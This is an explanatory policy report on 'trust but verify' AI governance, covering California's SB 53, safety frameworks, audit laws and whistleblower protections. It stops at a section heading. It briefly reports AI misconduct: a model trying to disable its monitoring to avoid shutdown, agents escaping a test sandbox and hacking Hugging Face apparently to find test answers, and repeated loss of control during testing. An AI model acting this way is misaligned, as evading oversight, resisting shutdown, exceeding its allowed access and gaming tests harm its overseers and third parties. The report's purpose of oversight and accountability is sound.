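# Trust but verify in AI governance: outside checks on developers' claims, and protection for whistleblowers and researchers

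## What trust but verify means for AI developers

"Trust but verify" is an approach to governing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Developers manage the risks of their own models and report on them, and outsiders get the means to check those reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the approach in June 2025. California adopted much of it that September in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its law on frontier AI, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

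The approach responds to a problem of unequal knowledge. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran, which results it left out of the announcement and what has gone wrong since release. A hospital choosing a system, an insurer pricing a policy or a legislator drafting a bill knows mostly what the developer chose to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Developers hold back details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, because those details could themselves help. Still, the gap is wide. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures, gave them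 on average 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about safeguards and 15% for information about what happens once people use the models. (Those scores predate SB 53.)

The gap would matter even if every developer were honest, for two reasons given by Brundage and colleagues. Developers have a limited ability to foresee how their systems will cause harm in the outside world, and the company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also wants to release it.

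### The two steps

Developers understand their own technology in ways that outsiders do not. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should use this expertise while ensuring that others can independently validate developers' claims. Legal protections for whistleblowers (employees or other insiders who report wrongdoing or danger) and for outside researchers support this checking, because both groups can reveal things that developers would not volunteer.

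Bommasani and colleagues call disclosure necessary for accountability but often insufficient. They argue that most information should be public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. For sensitive material, they would accept a smaller audience, such as a government agency or a certified auditor.

Some critics worry that disclosure will expose security weaknesses and trade secrets, or slow companies down. Others expect "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues reply to the first group that the industry discloses so little that it could disclose more with almost no harm of this kind. Competitors already know some of what developers keep from the public, and companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. This is a fair argument for the first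 improvements, but it will weaken as companies disclose more and the remaining secrets become the ones worth keeping. The worry about transparency washing is harder to dismiss, and it is the main reason to verify what companies disclose.

### Four kinds of claim

AI developers make claims about test results, safeguards, their own conduct and incidents, and verifying each kind of claim requires different evidence.

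Test results are the most familiar kind of claim developers make. Before OpenAI released its o3 model, the research group Epoch assessed it on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Bommasani and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that such assessments need firmer norms. Readers of a score should know how long the assessor had access to the model, who paid for the work and what the assessor was free to publish. The best way to confirm a result is for someone else to rerun the test on the same version of the model under the same conditions. A materially different score would count against the claim, as would proof that the developer tested one version and released another. Even if the scores match, the model may behave differently outside the test, because models can often detect when they are being tested.

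Developers make claims about the safeguards around their models. Anthropic, for example, reported in May 2025 that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Outsiders can test whether such safeguards work by trying to get past them. If they find one reliable way around the safeguards, the claim that they work is false. How much a failed attack supports the claim depends on how skilled the attackers were and how much time they had. Some safeguards can't be tested from outside. For example, an assessor has to inspect a company's systems to establish whether it limits which employees can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the finding goes out of date, sometimes within weeks, as the company changes its software.

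Trust but verify also applies to a developer's conduct. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Testing a model can't reveal whether the company skipped steps in its framework before releasing the model. The evidence is in dated records of decisions, internal messages and the recollections of staff. A release that came before the required sign-off would show that the company did not follow its framework. Bommasani and colleagues note that such a release might break no law, which complicates the position of an employee who wants to report it.

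Incidents are events in which a model causes harm or comes close to it, such as gaining unauthorised access to someone else's database. System logs can confirm a developer's account of an incident, but it is much harder to confirm that a list of incidents is complete. A single serious case that surfaces elsewhere shows that the list is incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues would therefore combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that serious reports are not lost among trivial ones. They also warn that compulsion may not be enough, since people under-report bad reactions to vaccines even where reporting is compulsory.

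An outside evaluator with access to the model can largely verify a test result and partly verify claims about safeguards, but can verify almost nothing about a developer's conduct without access to documents and people. Verification that consists only of testing models will therefore miss much of what developers promise.

### Who assesses, and how thoroughly

Policy writers sort assessments by who carries them out. The developer examines its own model in a first-party assessment, a contractor does so on the developer's behalf in a second-party assessment, and someone independent of the developer does so in a third-party assessment. Bommasani and colleagues see three advantages in third-party assessment: thousands of people are willing to do it, they bring a wider range of backgrounds and disciplines, and they have no commercial tie to the company. But Brundage and colleagues observe that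 independent assessors, who have the credibility that the developer's own staff lack, often don't have the staff's access. Much of the argument over verification is about how to combine credibility with access.

The categories also overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial influence but expect that developers may pay the auditors, and they call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

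An evaluation usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do, while an audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against evidence and a stated standard. An evaluator might measure how well a model finds flaws in software. An auditor would also ask whether the company ran the test it had promised, whether it tested the model it released, and whether the person who approved the release saw the result. Audits differ in thoroughness, so Brundage and colleagues propose grading them by assurance level, which states how much confidence the conclusion deserves. They have in mind what accountants call the expectations gap, the public's tendency to think that a clean audit rules out fraud when the auditor's task was narrower.

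### How the California report came about

The California report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which the state legislature had passed that year, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. In a statement from the California State Senate, Wiener rejected the suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis and added that voluntary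 commitments from industry are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public".

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help with that analysis (California Governor's Office, 2024, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*). Their group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. It published the final version on 17 June, while President Trump was pushing a spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (California Governor's Office, 2025, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*).

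The report endorsed no particular bill, but one was already before the legislature. That summer, Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, described SB 53 as a whistleblower bill that had passed the state Senate in May. By the time Newsom signed it, a year to the day after the veto, it also required developers to publish safety frameworks. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as building on the report's recommendations.

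### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Much of the report's case for verification comes from history, and two industries carry most of the weight.

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they publicly stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that would call for more studies. When regulation arrived in 1966, it required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. The companies had lobbied for that warning and fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. What they knew became public only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. The settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

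The energy industry behaved similarly. A 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers went on to model global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, who cite later work by Geoffrey Supran and others. Yet the company publicly called such projections speculative. An engineer told the Institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of expanding fossil fuel use.

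These cases show that companies can know of a grave risk, cast doubt on it in public and hide the contradiction for decades. They give weaker support to Bommasani and colleagues' further claim that third-party assessment of energy companies could have given policymakers the evidence for better decisions. Independent evidence already existed in both cases. Medical researchers had published on smoking, and ExxonMobil's projections agreed with those of academics, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. The public lacked proof that the companies privately accepted the science. That proof could have come from an employee with a memo or a court order for documents, but not from an outside laboratory.

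The argument for outside access is stronger for AI than for tobacco or climate change, because nobody outside a developer can examine a model that the developer uses only internally. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers without asking a tobacco company, and climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide for themselves.

The comparison is also unflattering, and perhaps unfair. Both industries are on the list because their deception was exposed, so they are weak evidence of how common such deception is. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters on the draft went further and called AI companies more cooperative, pointing to the safety reports they publish and the outside testers they invite in. This view has some support. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being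 able to help novices create known biological threats, while tobacco companies did not publish comparable warnings about cigarettes. Bommasani and colleagues answer that only time will show whether the companies' conduct matches their declarations. Even without bad motives, commercial pressure and honest error are reason enough to check developers' claims. Companies in other industries undergo financial audits every year without anyone treating it as an accusation.

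### Acting before the evidence is complete

Newsom had asked for policy based on "empirical evidence and science", which Bommasani and colleagues interpret broadly. In medicine, evidence-based policy has often prioritised randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too young for an equivalent, so they also accept historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They point out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without watching one explode.

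Some of their evidence about AI is anticipatory in this way. When testers indicated to OpenAI's o1 model that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Bommasani and colleagues concede that results like this probably do not demonstrate an immediate risk. A broad standard of evidence lets governments act before anyone is hurt, but it also admits findings that experts interpret very differently. On the same evidence, some think AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within months. As a partial safeguard, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine.

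In *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe what they call an evidence dilemma. They argue that AI changes so fast that governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. Bommasani and colleagues had taken the same idea from an international scientific report on AI safety, and in response they favoured policies that generate evidence. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as such a policy. They add that some of the dangers are no longer hypothetical, since models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws.

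Trust but verify is a sensible but incomplete response to the dilemma. A duty to report and submit to checks takes some time and privacy from companies even if the risks prove small, but it lets governments know sooner if they prove large. Knowing about a danger does not stop a company from releasing the model, however, and rules about evidence can entrench mistakes. For example, many early AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues consider that a poor proxy for risk when used alone, and they want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold. Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to demand, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

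Few people are qualified to make these judgements, and some of them go on to work for AI developers. Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

There is much less agreement on who should do the checking. Some would rely on developers' own reports, with penalties for false or missing ones. Others would give the work to private auditors under public rules, or to governments. Still others would rely on individuals, and would protect either employees who report risks from the inside or researchers who test models from the outside. Supporters of these five views can and do combine them. They disagree largely over four questions: how much access an outside check needs, what such checks have found so far, whether auditors who depend on developers can be independent of them, and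 whether protecting whistleblowers produces evidence.

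## The case for self-reporting backed by penalties

California built SB 53 largely on the view that developers can report on themselves, provided that the law punishes false or missing reports.

One argument for this view is that developers have the relevant expertise. A legislator drafting a law on biological risk would have to choose which tests a model must undergo, what score is too high and which safeguards should follow. Developers already make these choices and revise them as models improve. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law made these frameworks mandatory and left their technical content to the companies.

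Rules written now may also become outdated. A company can replace an old test in weeks, while a legislature may need a year or more to change a law. SB 53 contains very few technical numbers, and it requires the state's Department of Technology to annually review the definitions that depend on them.

A published promise also gives other people something to enforce. A prosecutor can compare the company's conduct with its own words, rather than having to show that it fell short of some general standard of care, which experts will dispute. Customers can write the promise into contracts, and journalists can check the next release against it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety policy in August 2025 and then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated it. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog group, noticed the violation, and Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported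 it in the week that Newsom signed SB 53.

The law reflects political compromise as well as a theory of regulation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required annual third-party audits, but SB 53 does not. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the final version.

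### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

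The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside the definition.

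| Duty | Who has it | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Release report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before release | The public |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
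| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds or require a company to hire an assessor. A California Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But a company must comply with the framework it publishes, and it must publish its reasons for any material change.

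When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third parties took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

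The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks from such use. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what developers should disclose about internal models, and proposed that disclosures cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The word "any" could also weaken the reporting duty. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

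Incident reports are also confidential, and developers need to file them only for a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

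SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not usually break it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the leading developers. Several violations could add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and demands for documents. Still, a company deciding whether to delay an important release would have little to fear from the fine alone. (The law also protects certain employees who report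 dangers or violations.)

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, though Illinois also requires audits. According to *New York RAISE Act*, an article in the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

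Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. New York's shorter deadline means it will receive reports sooner than California does, but those reports will cover the same kinds of incident.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has adopted a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI).

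Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including any attempt to hack other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
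- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some after meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, though they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

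On paper, the commitment to an external auditor goes further than SB 53. But the accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, also don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings, so outsiders may learn little more than that the company hired an auditor on time.

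State law could make the accord partly enforceable. A company that falsely announced it had met the commitments might violate California's ban on misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk. Openly abandoning a commitment would not violate the ban.

### How much developers disclose

The average score on the best-known measure of disclosure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell in 2025. The index scores companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper, co-written by Rishi Bommasani, the first-named author of the California report, interprets the fall as a reversal of earlier progress.

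The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the year before, so the rise to 58 is fairly good evidence that companies disclosed more. The eight developers in both rounds improved by 19 points on average. For the 2025 edition, the researchers added indicators, tightened several existing ones and scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the stricter indicators were meant to ensure that disclosures are useful. Some of the 18-point fall must come from these changes, but it is impossible to tell how much from the averages alone.

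The index is also an imperfect guide to what SB 53 can achieve. The 2025 scores came out before the law took effect, and companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release, where SB 53 requires little public disclosure. The scores do suggest that voluntary openness is fragile, which is an argument for compulsory disclosure.

Safety frameworks are closer to the law's purpose, and their quality matters more because SB 53 makes them enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so that others could check their judgement.

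Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero for committing to look for risks not yet identified. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

These are low marks against a demanding standard. The criteria adapt practices that industries such as nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop, and they build on a model of risk management that some of the same researchers helped write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents, and that a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Their comparison between companies is more useful. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

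The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for self-reporting than the scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

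SB 53 should help with unexplained changes, since companies must now publish their reasons. But it may make their promises even vaguer. A company that promises to pause development at a specific test score risks a penalty if it continues, while one that promises to "consider" a pause risks almost nothing. If the state penalises broken promises but sets no minimum for what companies must promise, lawyers will advise them to promise less.

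### The first year under SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned this kind of question about wording. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classed it as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

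The case shows how much an outsider can check when a developer publishes its promises. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its release report and make a specific accusation within days. But it could not settle whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

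The more serious test came in July, when AI agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious view. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the definition's fourth category, a model deceiving its developer, could apply. It was unclear from public information whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI, and it would be hard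 to show that the hack materially increased catastrophic risk. They observe that the law makes reporting depend on facts that a report is supposed to bring out. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, which did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security requirements. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect established developers from smaller rivals, but said the safeguards might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). By proposing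 monitoring, OpenAI concedes that a company can report only the incidents it notices.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation that included a subpoena. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found, and that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general.

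The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. The suit still supports part of the argument for published promises, since OpenAI's assurances about secure testing are central to the claim that it misled people. It is less encouraging about self-reporting because, if the complaint is right, Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about the attack, and the state learned through an investigation how often OpenAI had lost control.

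### Whether disclosure is enough

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had anticipated much of this. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it argued that the law requires companies to keep their commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they do. The state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and would probably catch only the most flagrant violations.

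ARI's second objection, which verification would not resolve, was that a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that promised almost nothing, or by replacing a strict commitment with a weak one. Even if a company discovered a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law would not require it to reduce the risk. ARI preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

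Defenders of SB 53 can accept most of this criticism. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If SB 53 generates evidence as they expect, legislators will have several years of frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports to help them decide which practices to require. As its title suggests, ARI's objection is strongest against SB 53 as a federal law, because Congress might take years to correct a mistake that California could fix in its next session.

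This is a good defence of starting with disclosure, but it depends on the reports containing what future lawmakers need. So far there is little public evidence that they do. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. This is partly because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, so even perfect compliance would be largely invisible to the public.

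From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual, anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition of those incidents, the report could leave out the Hugging Face hack.

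## The case for private auditors under public rules

Some evidence about a frontier model's risks should stay confidential, and few readers could interpret it even if companies published it. Supporters of private auditing therefore want qualified outsiders to examine the evidence in confidence and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do for company accounts. The state would set the rules and remove auditors who broke them.

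Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already routinely open their confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers, and their networks to specialists who try to break in. One good audit could also serve many customers, insurers and public bodies, so each wouldn't have to assess the model itself.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to civil servants for two reasons. First, most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt quickly to new kinds of model. Second, governments will also write and enforce the rules for AI companies, so leaving audits to others would stop a single institution from holding too much power over AI. But private auditors would need public supervision, because audits could otherwise become "compliance theater".

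The history of accountancy supports the call for supervision. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, cites the case and argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they approve. That risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, and Congress responded to the scandal by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

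### What auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. (SB 53 does not cover the last.) For each risk, auditors would check the company's claims, then compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

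Private auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A company may control its best-known product well while its researchers use an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. A model that passed its tests in March may behave differently in April because the company has connected a new tool or relaxed a filter. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together. Good safeguards on a public product give little protection if an intruder can copy the model's weights and run it without those safeguards.

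Auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run the company had not mentioned, and interviews could show whether staff follow the written procedures. Auditors would state the assurance level in each report, and their conclusions would lapse if the company changed something important. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more.

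### Supervision and demand

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, to supervise the auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for instance by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards, but the non-profit could pay more than the civil service and change its methods faster. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Creating such a body could take years, so in the meantime they want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund public assessments of audit quality.

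Auditors also need clients. Some developers might volunteer for audits to win cautious customers, and insurers could press developers to be audited. Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, partly because they lack the data to price it, and audits could supply that data. Governments could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces unless an accredited auditor had examined it.

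None of this would sway a company with few customers to reassure, such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. Brundage and colleagues therefore also discuss a legal requirement, which lawmakers could attach to the thresholds in existing transparency laws, though they do not recommend a particular design. Several of the paper's many co-authors have a potential conflict of interest because they work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain work if auditing expands.

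### Three state laws

Of the three state laws on AI auditing passed in 2026, only Illinois's requires anyone to undergo an audit. California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, organise the market for auditors. Newsom signed both on 9 September.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compels an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Who must do what | The Government Operations Agency must set rules for certifying independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 | The same agency must open a register by 1 January 2029, and auditors must then join it before selling certain audits | Large frontier developers must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large |
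| Who approves auditors | The agency | Nobody; the agency registers them without endorsing them | Nobody; the developer chooses |
| What becomes public | The agency's criteria | Auditors' details and procedures | A summary of the findings and a redacted report |
| What is missing | A duty to publish audit findings | A duty to publish audit findings, and a test of competence before registration | State certification of auditors, and a right for the state to see the full report |

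SB 813 creates a voluntary state qualification for auditors. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods for assessing risk and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also decide when to suspend an auditor, for example over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. The 2028 deadline applies only to these rules, so California could meet it without certifying anyone.

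The final version of the bill also has applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods instead of having the state write safety standards. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one based on emerging best practice, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

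AB 1405 regulates who may sell a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This definition may not cover a test that a developer commissions for another purpose. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to give the company a signed report with its results, suggested remedies and any important gaps in the evidence or access it had. The auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

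Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and the state's accountancy board will investigate licensed accountants. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

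Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's definition of a large frontier developer. It passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

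The audit covers the part of the act that resembles SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, release reports, internal use and misleading statements. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with these rules, and must assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the act's separate rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, or judge whether the framework is strict enough. A company that promises very little can therefore pass, which was ARI's complaint about SB 53.

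The state has limited powers to check the auditor's work. It receives the redacted report, but the act does not entitle it to the full one. The maximum penalty for a first violation, including skipping the audit, is $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a thorough audit to cost. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million.

Virginia may go further than Illinois in vetting auditors. Its legislature has asked a commission to study whether the state should license them, and the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

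### How SB 813 lost its protection from lawsuits

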